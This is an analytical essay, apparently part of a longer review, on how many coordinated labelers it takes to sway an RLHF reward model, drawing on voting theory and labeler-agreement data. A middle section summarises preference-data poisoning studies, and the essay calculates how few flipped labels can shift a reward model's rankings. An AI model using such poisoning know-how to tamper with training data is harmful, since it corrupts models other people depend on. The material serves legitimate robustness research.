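Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, worked out in general when a coalition needs about √n voters and when it needs a fixed share. The model uses two imaginary adversaries to find the worst case. The first picks each voter's probability distribution over rankings from a given set, choosing the distributions that make the election easiest to influence. Every distribution in the set must give each ranking some minimum probability. The voters then vote independently, and the second adversary may alter up to a share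 ψ of the votes. Finally, the coalition itself, with at most B members, tries to change the result.

When ψ is zero, the probability that some coalition of size B can succeed is of the order of min(B/√n, 1). Up to a constant factor, each extra member adds 1/√n to the probability until the coalition has about √n members. This holds for three or more options under scoring rules with whole-number points, instant-runoff voting, Copeland's method and several other familiar rules. It applies both to coalitions whose members must prefer the new winner and to the margin of victory, where anybody may change their vote.

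The result, though, requires that some mixture of the available distributions make all rankings equally likely. In one of Xia's examples, two distributions are skewed in opposite directions. The adversary can give one to half the voters and the other to the rest, so that the skews cancel. The condition guarantees that the adversary can produce a tie, which is the worst case.

For generalized scoring rules, min(B/√n, 1) remains an upper bound on the order of the probability without that condition, but the true probability may be far smaller. Xia's most general theorem allows four outcomes, which depend on where the average vote can lie in the space of possible vote shares. The table applies them to a single comparison in which a coalition flips labels to turn a lead for B into a lead for A. (These examples are not Xia's.)

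| Probability of success | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | No possible set of votes allows the change | Only labelers who truly prefer A may join, and they already choose A |
| Exponentially small in n | The average vote always lies where even an unlimited coalition couldn't make the change | Labelers choose A 55% of the time, so B almost never has a lead to lose |
| Rises until the coalition reaches order √n | The average vote can lie on a tie | Labelers choose A and B equally often |
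| Jumps at a coalition of order n | The average vote can't lie on a tie, but a large enough coalition can make the change | Labelers choose B 55% of the time, so the jump comes at flips of 5% of the labels |

In the linear case, the probability is exponentially small below one fixed share of the votes and reaches its full order above a slightly higher one. The theorem doesn't cover coalitions right at the threshold, and its constants may grow exponentially with the number of options. Xia also cites an earlier result of his for votes drawn independently from one distribution. With probability approaching one, either no coalition is large enough for a given kind of influence, or the number of voters needed is zero, of order √n, or of order n, rather than something in between such as n^(3/4).

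The contamination step shows the role of shares more clearly. Suppose ψ, the share of votes altered by contamination, is a positive constant and the coalition has at most order √n members. Apart from cases where success is impossible, the coalition's probability of success is at least some positive constant if changing ψn votes can bring the average vote to a tie, and exponentially small otherwise. Xia remarks that the contamination can be seen as doing the coalition's job. For a 55–45 comparison, a contamination of 5% is enough to produce a tie, but 1% isn't.

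Xia included contamination partly to allow for correlated votes, because failing to do so was a serious weakness of earlier models. For labels, contamination could represent a batch of careless work or an instruction that many labelers misread in the same way. A few per cent of such labels could bring a 55–45 comparison close to a tie, where a small coalition might change the result. But those labels would have to come from outside the coalition, because a coalition of √n is too small to supply them.

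### How much agreement stops a coalition

Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, modelled agreement among voters by having each one adopt the same reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise rank the options at random. He found a critical value of θ for every standard rule that uses rankings, apart from a few cases with three or four options where it depends on how the rule breaks ties. In a large election, a coalition can almost always change the winner if θ is below the critical value, and almost never if θ is above it.

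For the Borda rule with m options, the critical value is (m − 2)/(m + 1), which is 25% for three options, 40% for four and 73% for ten. Plurality's critical value stays below one third for any number of options. Instant-runoff voting has a critical value of zero, so any agreement protects it in a large enough electorate. The Borda figures seem to count against the view that a little agreement defeats a coalition, and a standard reward model follows the Borda rule in a balanced design.

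But Durand does not limit the coalition's size. It can include every voter who truly prefers the new winner to the old one, but no one else. In his model, a share (1 − θ)/2 of the electorate prefers any given rival to the old winner. At the critical value of θ for three options, that share is 37.5%.

A short calculation, which is not in Durand's paper, gives the number of voters who must change their ballots. Call the options 1, 2 and 3, in the order of the reference ranking. Option 1's Borda total exceeds option 2's by an average of θ points per voter. The voters who prefer 2 to 1 make up a share (1 − θ)/2 of the electorate, and they can help option 2 by ranking it first and option 1 last. A third of them already do so, and each of the others narrows the gap by one point by switching to that ballot. Closing the gap therefore requires a share θ of the electorate to switch, and only a share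 (1 − θ)/3 can. The two shares are equal at θ = 1/4, which is Durand's critical value.

If θ is 2%, option 1 beats option 2 by 51–49, and a coalition needs 2% of the electorate, however large the electorate is. The needed share falls towards zero only at θ = 0, which Durand excludes because it is the exact tie studied in earlier work. The critical value is the level of agreement at which even all the willing voters together are too few, but a coalition already needs a fixed share at levels of agreement well below that.

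The share of voters needed to undo a lead gets smaller as options are added. With ten options, a voter who ranks the two contenders next to each other can shift the difference between their scores by eight points, so as little as 0.25% of the electorate could undo the same 51–49 lead. The number of voters needed still grows in proportion to the electorate, but that proportion can be small.

Durand tested the model on preference data from Netflix and from FairVote, an American group that campaigns for electoral reform. It predicted well which rules were more vulnerable than others, but the rates differed greatly between the two datasets. For a reward model, the restriction on who may join the coalition matters more than this ranking of rules. With only two responses, every rule he studied has a critical value of zero, because people who prefer A already choose A. Labelers paid to choose A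 needn't prefer it, and the number of them required equals B's lead among the honest labelers.

### How often labelers disagree

Most preference data has only one label per comparison, so it can't show how close the comparisons are. One example is PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people from many countries. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) points out that no two people in PRISM rated the same item, so the dataset has no agreement rate.

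MultiPref is one of the exceptions. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two experts with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. Jha found that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the comparisons. Only 27.6% had agreement within both groups, and on 9.2% of those, or about 265 comparisons, the experts preferred one response and the crowdworkers preferred the other. The groups' majorities also diverged about as often when the two AI models that wrote the responses differed greatly in quality as when they were closely matched.

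*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counted a comparison as diverging if labelers disagreed about which response was better, excluding cases where everybody had at most a slight preference. By that standard, about 39% of comparisons in MultiPref diverge, as do 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five labelers per comparison. In 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, some labelers found one response significantly better while others found the other significantly better.

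Newer datasets also vary in how often labelers agree. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three labelers each chose among four possible labels. All three agreed on 39% of the items, exactly two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. Random guessing would have produced 6%, 56% and 38%. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), whose comparisons concern how AI agents handle private information, is less contested, with two labelers of the same pair agreeing 78% of the time.

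These rates are weak evidence of how many comparisons are tied. If labelers make a plain choice between two responses and a share 1/2 + d prefer one of them, two labelers agree with probability 1/2 + 2d². This is 50% for an exact tie and 50.5% for a 55–45 split, so agreement rates hardly distinguish a comparison that a coalition of √n can reverse from one that needs a tenth of the labels. An average rate is also consistent with very different mixes of comparisons. If PrivacyAlign's labels are treated as plain choices, its 78% agreement would fit a dataset in which every comparison split about 87–13, or one in which 44% of comparisons were exact ties and the rest were unanimous.

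Individual comparisons with only four labels are no more informative. Suppose the labels split two against two, and every true share of people preferring the first response was equally likely beforehand. The chance that the true share lies between 45% and 55% is about 19%, and the chance that it lies between 49.5% and 50.5% is about 2%. Most split comparisons in such data would have a clear majority if enough people labeled them.

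*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries. It has more labels per prompt than most datasets, with at least ten labelers on 2,582 of its prompts. Ten labels still leave a standard error of 16 percentage points in the estimated share of people who prefer one response. Reducing that error to half a point would take about 10,000 labels on one comparison.

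Their work also suggests that developers partly decide how contested the data is. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, who chose among responses written or selected to express contrasting values. Preferences varied widely within every country. Language models don't offer such contrasts by default. When the researchers sampled four ordinary responses to a prompt, in 60–80% of cases none leaned towards traditional values, or none towards values of economic and physical security. They built Community Alignment by asking a model for several responses at once, with diverse values. Data collected this way should contain more comparisons on which people really disagree. Ordinary sampling may instead produce near ties because the two responses differ too little for anyone to care. A coalition could easily win those comparisons but would gain little.

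### Real disagreement and careless labels

Inattentive labelers could also produce near ties. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of the diverging comparisons and sorted them by cause. The most common cause was length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Formatting and prompts with more than one reasonable reading were also frequent causes. They concluded that most disagreement reflects personal taste, but they had no category for inattention. The closest was errors in the responses, which one labeler may notice and another miss. Errors played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

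A better test is whether people agree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one person in PRISM rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The paper also uses PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

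The less consistent half of the PluriHarms labelers gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent labelers changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

That figure concerns harm ratings, so it doesn't directly apply to comparisons between responses. The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts, so someone who carefully distinguishes mild privacy questions from severe ones could look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that inattention might explain much of what they found, but report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks.

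The effect of careless labels on a coalition depends on whether those labels lean in one direction. If a share c of labelers choose at random, the margin shrinks from d to (1 − c)d. With 30% of labelers guessing, a 70–30 split becomes 64–36, and the lead among 10,000 labels falls from 4,000 to 2,800. This helps the coalition, but it still needs a fixed share of the labels. At 10,000 labels, guessing alone would bring a 55–45 split within the crossover margin only if at least 90% of labelers guessed. Careless labels that lean one way, as they did in PluriHarms, can move a comparison to a tie or past it, but they could just as easily move it further away.

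Differences between groups of labelers have a similar effect. When Jha switched from expert to crowd labels, the win rates of the six models in MultiPref shifted by amounts with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. Part of this is sampling error, since each model appeared in only about 3,500 comparisons on average. But any part due to who the labelers were would remain no matter how many labels the same groups supplied. At 10,000 labels, the sampling error of a win rate is half a percentage point. If the choice of labelers can move the result by one or two points, a coalition of 100 among 10,000 has a small effect by comparison, and its power depends on its share of the labels, as in an election where a common influence sways all voters in the same direction.

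Trained reward models provide some further evidence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry models to MultiPref and tested them on comparisons that most labelers had called ties. On average, the models assigned the higher-scoring response a 58% probability of winning when trained on every label, and 66% when trained on majority votes. These probabilities correspond to reward gaps of roughly 0.3 and 0.7, far above a crossover gap of 0.02. The dataset is small, so some of the gap is estimation error. But a coalition has to reverse whatever gap the model fits, and that gap can be large even where labelers judge the responses equal.

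The case for a fixed share is weakest when labels are few. With ten labels on a comparison, the crossover margin is 16 points, so the square-root threshold applies to every split closer than about 66–34. Near that split the two thresholds hardly differ, since three added labels are about the square root of ten and also match the expected lead in a 65–35 split. The thresholds differ substantially only where hundreds or thousands of labels bear on the same reward gap, as on arenas, where neighbouring chatbots may already be close to the crossover. If an arena kept collecting votes on the same chatbots, the coalition needed to swap two neighbours would start to grow in proportion to the votes.

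## The case that influence grows with share and has no threshold

An election has a threshold because a candidate who falls one vote short gets nothing, whereas a reward model assigns numbers that can move by any amount. If the other labelers are evenly split on a comparison, a coalition with 1% of the labels raises the fitted probability of its response from 50% to 50.5%, whether there are a thousand labels or a million. If the chatbot then gives that response 50.5% of the time, the coalition's influence is proportional to its share, with no minimum size.

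### A fitted model acts like a random labeler

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues proved the general result behind this in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). They studied how an AI system should combine the preferences of people who disagree, not how large a coalition has to be.

In their model, every response has a list of numerical features, and each person values it at a weighted sum of those features, with weights of their own. Let α_z be the list of feature differences between the two responses in comparison z. A person with weights θ_n then values the first response above the second by α_z · θ_n. The reward model has the same form but only one set of weights, θ. When a user's question calls for one of two responses, the chatbot gives the first with the Bradley-Terry probability

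P_z = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_z · θ)).

Each label pushes θ along α_z, with force 1 − P_z if the labeler chose the first response and −P_z if the labeler chose the second. Let s_z be the share of labels for the first response. At the maximum of the likelihood the pushes cancel, so, averaging over all the comparisons in the training data,

average of P_z α_z = average of s_z α_z.

This is the win-total equation again, with features in place of responses. For example, if length is a feature, the responses the model picks have the same average length as the ones the labelers picked.

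The chatbot's advantage over a coin toss for person n is the average of (P_z − 1/2)(α_z · θ_n) over the questions users ask. If users ask the same mix of questions as the labelers saw, the equation above lets us replace P_z with s_z. Each person therefore does exactly as well, on average, as if the chatbot answered each question by copying the choice of a randomly drawn labeler.

The model matches a random labeler on average but can differ from one on single questions. Suppose two comparisons have identical feature differences but were labeled by different people. The first response got 90% of the labels on one and 10% on the other. The model can't tell the comparisons apart, so it gives the first response half the time on both, while a random labeler would give it 90% of the time on one and 10% on the other. Someone who cares only about these features gains on one question what they lose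 on the other, so their average is the same with the model as with a random labeler.

The result depends on three conditions. First, people must value responses through the features the model uses. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider this assumption exact only if developers freeze the language model and train a linear layer on top. Second, the fit must reach its maximum. A penalty on large weights shifts the result by a known amount, and stopping after a single pass over the data presumably shifts it too. Third, the chatbot must choose its answers with the fitted probabilities. This condition is the most doubtful, because developers usually train a chatbot to score as high as it can.

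### What a coalition gets for its labels

The right-hand side of the equation is a plain average over labels. Flipping one label on comparison z changes it by α_z/n, where n is the total number of labels, regardless of how anyone else labeled. If a coalition supplies a share c of the labels on every comparison, the result is (1 − c) times what the honest labelers would have produced plus c times what the coalition would have produced alone. This follows from the equation, although Wojtowicz and colleagues don't apply it to coalitions.

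The table shows this alongside the chances of winning in the earlier fair-coin example, with 10,000 honest labelers instead of voters. It assumes that the reward model fits this comparison on its own.

| Labels the coalition adds for A | Chance that A gets the higher reward | Average probability that the chatbot gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 50.05% |
| 100 | 84% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 54.5% |
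| 3,000 | almost 100% | 61.5% |

A small coalition has much more influence over which answer ranks first than over how often the chatbot gives that answer. Ten labels raise A's chance of ranking first by four percentage points, but raise the probability that the chatbot gives A by only 0.05 points. Even a coalition that supplies 3,000 of 13,000 labels leaves B with more than a third of the chatbot's answers.

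The square root still marks the size at which a coalition's effect would stand out from chance. In 10,000 labels, chance alone moves the honest share by about half a percentage point, as much as a coalition of 100 does. A coalition of ten has too small an effect to distinguish from that noise, but averaged over many such datasets, its effect is exactly a tenth of that of the coalition of 100.

A coalition can concentrate its influence. If it has 1% of all labels and puts them on comparisons that make up 2% of the dataset, it supplies half the labels there. Its influence on those questions is fifty times larger than if it had spread its labels evenly, though its average influence over all questions is no larger.

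### Why a single labeler has no reason to lie

Economists call a procedure strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting what they want. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the standard fit converges to a strategyproof rule as labelers become deterministic, meaning that they always pick the response they value more. If labels are noisy, a labeler can gain by exaggerating. The proof treats each question as a separate vote. A labeler's vote on a question can only raise or lower the probability of the response they prefer, so an honest vote is best on every question and therefore best overall. If every labeler has the same weight on all questions, the rule is a random dictatorship, in which one person is picked at random and decides. Lying changes the result only when the liar is picked, and the liar then gets a worse result than they would have by being honest.

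This is consistent with the earlier example, in which labelers put B above A by choosing C over A on 201 labels. The fit is the same, and only the use of the rewards differs. Suppose users ask about each of the three pairs equally often and the chatbot answers with the fitted probabilities. The labelers who preferred B to A and A to C now get B over A slightly more often, but they also get C more often against both A and B. Because the identity fixes the total, they end up exactly as badly off as if the chatbot had given C instead of A on an extra 2% of the A-C questions and changed nothing else. Choosing C over A helps them only if the order of A and B is all that matters, as it is under the Borda rule.

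Strategyproofness applies to individuals, and a group can still gain by trading votes. In an example that isn't from the paper, two labelers disagree on two questions, and each cares ten times as much about a different one. If both vote honestly, their votes cancel out. If each gives way on the question they care less about, each gains ten times what they give up. A coalition whose members all want the same answers can't gain by trading votes among themselves, because honest labels already serve it best. It can gain influence only by getting others to label against their own views, and each recruit adds the same small amount.

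### What the majority gives up

A chatbot that copies random labelers gives the minority's answer some of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much this reduces welfare in four datasets of real choices about who should get a donor kidney, where a charity should send surplus food, whom to save in trolley problems, and which AI response is better. The choices between AI responses come from 2,387 labelers in Community Alignment, the dataset of deliberately varied responses described earlier. They fitted weights to each person's choices, then compared total welfare under an equal-weight random dictatorship with the highest total possible.

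| Dataset | Majority's average lead over the minority | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food donation | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

The loss falls as the majority's lead grows, as simple arithmetic predicts. If everybody cared equally about every question and each question split 80–20, always following the majority would be best, and following a randomly drawn labeler would lose 40% of the majority rule's gain over a coin toss. In Community Alignment, the average lead is also 60 points but the loss is only 26%, presumably because the splits are uneven. Little is lost on questions with near-unanimous answers, and those questions contribute most of the welfare.

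This evidence covers only four datasets, and it comes from calculations on estimated preferences rather than tests of trained chatbots. Some of the estimates are also poor. For a sample of 200 people in the trolley data, the fitted weights predicted held-out choices with a log loss of 1.0, which is worse than the 0.69 from guessing 50% every time. Errors of that size could make people look more divided than they are.

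For developers, though, the table suggests a reason to avoid this rule, which loses the largest proportion of achievable welfare where opinion is most divided. A chatbot that always gave the better-supported answer could recover some of that welfare, but coalitions would again have a reason to compete over which answer wins.

### Measurements at different shares

Researchers have deliberately corrupted preference data and measured how the effect changes with the share they altered. These studies don't use coordinated labelers, so they are only indirect evidence about coalitions.

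Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, altered between 0.01% and 5% of the comparisons in Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset and counted how often chatbots trained on the data mentioned a chosen name. They tested three chatbots with two names each. The logarithm of the frequency rose roughly linearly with the altered share, and the linear fit was close in most cases. The data shows no minimum share below which the alterations had no effect.

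But the effect wasn't proportional to the share either. The fitted lines are straight in the logarithm of the frequency, so they imply exponential growth, with the frequency doubling for every additional 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points of altered data. One typical line goes from 0.06% with no altered data to 0.25% at a share of 1% and 4.5% at a share of 3%. This growth can't continue indefinitely, since another line would pass 100% at a share of 2.7%. The altered comparisons also contained edited responses, so flipping the same number of labels alone might have had a different effect.

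In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) changed only the labels in HH-RLHF, flipping 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them at random, and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The average reward gap between the preferred and the rejected response fell steadily as more labels were flipped. Curves fitted to these results show the gap halving at 16% flipped labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

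Under the random-labeler identity, flipping a share f of the labels at random multiplies the distance between s_z and one half by 1 − 2f. The reward gap should therefore halve when 25% of labels are flipped for near ties, and somewhat earlier for lopsided comparisons. Wu's two figures fall on either side of this prediction. A practical difference between the models, such as how closely each fits the data after one pass, might explain the spread.

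With 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy on held-out comparisons dropped by only 0.9 percentage points, but it reversed the order of the two responses in 11% of them. Almost as many comparisons must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of these reversals might have occurred between any two training runs, even with the same labels.

Even when Wu used reward models to pick winners, the benefit declined gradually as he flipped more of their training labels. He had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used the corrupted reward models to select the best response to each. Judged by the reward model trained on clean labels, the benefit of selection disappeared when 50% of the labels were flipped. The winner for a single prompt can change abruptly, but different prompts change at different points, so the average over 200 prompts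 is smooth.

The same smoothing would apply to a coalition that cares about many comparisons. If honest shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a coalition with 5% of the labels on each comparison would reverse about 2.6% of the comparisons in a large dataset, and one with 10% would reverse about 5.6%. The threshold matters to a coalition trying to win one particular comparison, but one trying to tilt a chatbot's answers across a whole subject gets results roughly in proportion to its share, even if every answer is winner-takes-all.

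Other recent work also supports the view that there is no safe minimum, though it provides less evidence about the shape of the curve. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that the performance of DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, drops rapidly as the share of flipped labels rises. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves that a flip changes the gradient of the reward-model fit by an amount that doesn't depend on the current parameters. In a linear model that amount is the feature difference, so a thousand flips on one comparison change the gradient a thousand times as much as one flip. However, according to the paper, the effect on the final chatbot depends on how developers then train it.

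### Training that maximises reward

The main objection to the random-labeler picture concerns that last stage, because training for high rewards can turn a tiny reward gap into a near-certain choice. Developers usually limit this training with a penalty for moving too far from the reference policy, meaning the probabilities with which the chatbot gave each response before this training. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, set out the standard version. Training maximises the average reward minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The best policy π then gives response y with a probability proportional to

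π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ),

where π_ref is the reference policy and r(y) is the reward.

When responses A and B are equally likely under the reference policy, the trained chatbot's log-odds of giving A over B are (r_A − r_B)/τ. At τ = 1 the chatbot reproduces the fitted probabilities, as the random-labeler identity requires. With a smaller τ, the same reward gap produces more lopsided odds.

A coalition with 5% of the labels on an otherwise evenly split pair raises the fitted probability from 0.50 to 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.525. The reward gap is ln(0.525/0.475) = 0.10. The table shows how often the trained chatbot gives the coalition's response, for this coalition and three others.

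| Coalition's share of labels | Reward gap | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 50.05% | 50.5% | 52.5% |
| 1% | 0.02 | 50.5% | 55% | 73% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 73% | 99% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | almost 100% |

These values of τ mean little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ. Training may also stop before the chatbot reaches the policy in the formula, which would leave its choices less extreme.

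The reference policy can limit a coalition's influence. If the coalition's response starts at a probability of 1% instead of 50%, a reward gap of 0.10 raises it to only 2.7% at τ = 0.1, though to 60% at τ = 0.02. This may partly explain a result in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which altered 10% of the comparisons and trained two chatbots with DPO. The chatbots learned the planted preference, but it carried over only partly to the responses they generated for new prompts.

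The formula could also explain the exponential growth that Fu and colleagues found, though they don't propose this. The probability of a rare response is nearly proportional to exp(r/τ). If the reward rises in proportion to the share of data altered, the response's frequency grows exponentially until the response is no longer rare. DPO, which they used for these tests, has the same optimal policy in theory, so a proportional effect on the reward can appear as exponential growth in the chatbot's answers.

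In practice, DPO can favor one response more strongly than the formula predicts. Calandriello and colleagues relay an argument that the separate reward model restrains training, and that without it DPO may converge to policies that always give the same response. For example, when each comparison has only one label, an unrestricted fit pushes the reward gap toward infinity, and no positive τ can offset that. Identity preference optimization (IPO) instead fits each label to a finite target. For two responses that start out equally likely, its optimum gives A log-odds of (p − 1/2)/τ, where p is the share of labels for A. At τ = 0.02, the 5% coalition would then get its preferred response 78% of the time, compared with 99% under DPO. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues also found the smallest effect under IPO, with an average score of 22.7, compared with 27.6 to 30.0 for DPO and three other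 methods.

### Where a threshold comes back

So a small τ brings back something like a threshold, but it need not be the square-root one. When honest labelers are evenly split, a coalition with a share c produces a reward gap of about 2c, which the formula turns into log-odds of 2c/τ. A share of τ/2 gets the coalition its response 73% of the time, and a share of 1.5τ gets it 95% of the time. Neither figure depends on the number of labels. For a fixed τ, the coalition size needed therefore grows linearly with the number of labels, even though the honest labelers are tied, and the coalition's influence rises gradually around that threshold.

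The square-root threshold returns when τ is small compared with the chance variation in the reward gap, which is about 2/√n for n labels on an evenly split comparison. If τ is far below that, chance variation in the honest labels will usually make the chatbot nearly certain to give one of the two answers, and a coalition has to match that variation, as it would in an election. To change the result substantially, the coalition needs roughly √n labels or τn/2 labels, whichever is larger.

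At τ = 0.02, the square-root and linear numbers are both 100 for 10,000 labels. The larger number applies, which is the linear one for a million labels (10,000 versus 1,000) and the square root for 100 labels (10 versus 1). More data therefore moves a comparison away from the square-root threshold unless developers also reduce τ in proportion to 1/√n, which they have no obvious reason to do. Best-of-N sampling is different because it uses only the order of the rewards, so the thresholds for picking a winner apply in full to any single pair of responses.

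In this argument, n is the number of labels that affect one reward gap. In most real datasets, that includes labels on other prompts with similar features.

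## The case that shared features set the number

A reward model computes every reward from the same learned features, such as length, politeness or the presence of a list. A labeler who judges two recipes therefore also slightly influences how the model ranks two replies about tax. The size of the coalition then depends on how many labels affect the features that separate two responses. There can be far more of these labels than there are on the comparison itself, and far fewer than there are in the dataset.

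### How far one flip travels

Suppose, as in the random-labeler result, that the reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features. Let θ be the list of weights and x the list of feature differences between the two responses in a comparison, so that the reward gap is x'θ, the sum of each difference times its weight. The fit again settles where

Σ P x = Σ o x.

The sums run over all labels. P is the fitted probability of the first response, and o is 1 if the labeler chose that response and 0 otherwise.

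Flipping a label from the second response to the first adds x to the right-hand side, and the weights must move until the left-hand side has grown by the same amount. If a reward gap grows by a small amount, P grows by P(1 − P) times that amount. A small change Δθ in the weights therefore raises the left-hand side by HΔθ, where

H = Σ P(1 − P) x x'

is a d-by-d matrix that records how much the labels reveal about each feature and each pair of features. Setting HΔθ equal to x gives Δθ = H⁻¹x. For a target pair of responses whose features differ by t, one flip thus changes the reward gap by approximately

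t'H⁻¹x.

This influence approximation is a standard first-order calculation for fits of this kind. It is accurate as long as the flipped labels are a small part of the evidence about the features involved, and it works even if no one has labeled the target pair.

Suppose that in 10,000 comparisons one response is one unit longer than the other, and that in another 400 one response quotes a religious text and the other doesn't. No comparison differs in both features. Each comparison has one label, and honest labelers would split evenly on all of them. Each label then adds 1/4 to H for its feature.

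| | Length, 10,000 comparisons | Quotation, 400 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| H for this feature | 2,500 | 100 |
| Change in the weight per flip | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| Sampling error of the weight | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Flips that match the sampling error | 50 | 10 |
| Added labels that match it | 100 | 20 |

A coalition that wants the model to favor quotations needs about 20 added labels, the square root of 400. The 10,000 labels on length don't raise that number, and neither would a million labels on other subjects.

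If one target response contains five quotations and the other none, each flip moves their reward gap by 0.05 instead of 0.01. The sampling error of the gap also grows fivefold, so a coalition still needs ten flips to match it. But the extra quotations reduce the number of flips needed when other features favor the competing response. If well-measured features such as accuracy put the coalition's response 0.3 behind, the coalition needs 30 flips to close the gap with one quotation and six with five.

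The same count applies when honest labelers lean one way. A 55–45 split against quotations gives the feature a weight of about −0.2, which takes 20 flips to cancel. A 55–45 split on length takes 500 flips. Both are 5% of the labels that affect the feature's weight, but 20 flips are only 0.002% of a dataset of a million labels, so a linear threshold can be a tiny share of the data.

### Labels per feature

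The example generalises, though the following derivation doesn't come from a published paper on coalitions. For any target pair, a coalition needs at least 1/√(x'H⁻¹x) flips on comparison x to shift the pair's reward gap by as much as its sampling error. If each response has its own reward, x'H⁻¹x is the effective resistance from the electrical-network formula. With shared features, the sum of P(1 − P)x'H⁻¹x over all n labels equals d, the number of features. If all the splits are nearly even, the average of x'H⁻¹x is therefore about 4d/n. A coalition working with typical comparisons needs at least about ½√(n/d) flips or √(n/d) added labels, and it can reach that minimum if the target pair's feature differences resemble those in the comparisons.

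So the average electorate is n/d, the number of labels per feature. In the special case of separate rewards, a prompt with m responses and T labels has m − 1 independent rewards, and the formula gives √(T/(m − 1)), the sampling error found earlier for balanced designs.

HH-RLHF has 160,800 comparisons. With 4,096 features, a typical size for the internal summary of a small language model, that is about 39 labels per feature. The square root of 39 is about six, compared with 401 for the whole dataset. A coalition of six probably couldn't do much to a real reward model, though. Many of the features are almost redundant, and a penalty on large weights or a single pass over the data keeps the weights on poorly measured features small. Keeping these weights small reduces the effect of a flipped label and the effect of chance by roughly the same factor, so it doesn't raise the number of flips needed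 to match chance. But the ranking of most responses then depends on a smaller set of well-measured features, each with more labels.

Overlap between features can also make an electorate much smaller than it looks. Suppose the two responses differ in length in 10,000 comparisons, and in 9,900 of these the longer response also contains a list. If the model has features for both length and lists, only the other 100 comparisons can separate their effects. For two target responses that differ only in length, flipping one of those 100 labels moves the gap by 0.04, while flipping any of the 9,900 doesn't move it. The electorate is therefore 100 labels, but it would be all 10,000 if the model had no feature for lists.

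The count also assumes independent labels, which is doubtful if the same people label many comparisons. Suppose 100 people supply 100 labels each on a feature, and each person always chooses the same way. Chance then moves the lead by about 1,000 labels, instead of the 100 expected if the labels were independent. A coalition needs about ten people, who together supply 1,000 labels, so the threshold is the square root of the number of people rather than the number of labels.

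How the threshold grows with the dataset depends on whether developers also switch to models with more features. If the features stay fixed, n/d grows with n, and the coalition must still grow with the square root of the dataset's size, but from a lower starting point. If developers add features as the dataset grows, n/d may hardly change, and the same small coalition could be enough for a much larger dataset. Developers with access to the features could compute H and check the threshold for any pair of responses they worry about.

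### Where the fit stops following Borda

With shared features, the fit usually can't give each response the reward that its own labels imply, so the link with scoring rules no longer holds. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that fits linear in the features can violate two standard requirements for voting rules, whether they use the Bradley-Terry likelihood or almost any other convex loss. The first, Pareto optimality, requires that if everyone prefers A to B, the result ranks A above B. The second, pairwise majority consistency, applies when a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and requires the result to match that ranking if the features allow it. The Borda rule satisfies the first requirement but not the second.

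Their counterexample for Pareto optimality starts with three responses described by two features, such as detail and warmth. Response C has neither, B has one unit of each, and A has two units of detail and one of warmth. Suppose 60% of labelers value both features equally, so they rank A first, then B, then C. The other 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank the responses in reverse. The Bradley-Terry rewards that best fit these labels are evenly spaced, with B about 0.27 above C and A about 0.27 above B. The only weights that produce these rewards are about 0.27 for detail and zero for warmth.

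Suppose a variant of C has 0.1 units less detail and 0.2 units more warmth. The first group prefers it to C because the extra warmth outweighs the lost detail, and the second group prefers it because it has less detail. But the model scores it 0.027 below C. (The 60–40 split and the sizes of these changes are illustrative.) To produce a violation within the data, the paper adds a near-copy of every response to the comparisons, similar enough to the original that the fitted weights hardly change. Everyone then prefers one response to another and the labels record this, but the fitted model still ranks the two in the wrong order.

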